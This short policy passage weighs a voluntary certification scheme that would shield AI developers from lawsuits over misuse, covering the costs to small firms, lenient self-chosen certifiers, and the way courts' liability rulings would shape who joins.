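The scheme would impose no direct cost on small developers, since they could stay out. But if certification were expensive, large companies could buy legal protection that smaller competitors could not afford. Developers would also choose their own certifiers, which has tended to make certifiers lenient in other industries. The scheme's effects also depend on how often courts hold developers liable for misuse. If they seldom do, protection from lawsuits is worth little and few companies will join. If they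 often do, many will join, but victims of misuse may lose their best chance of compensation.
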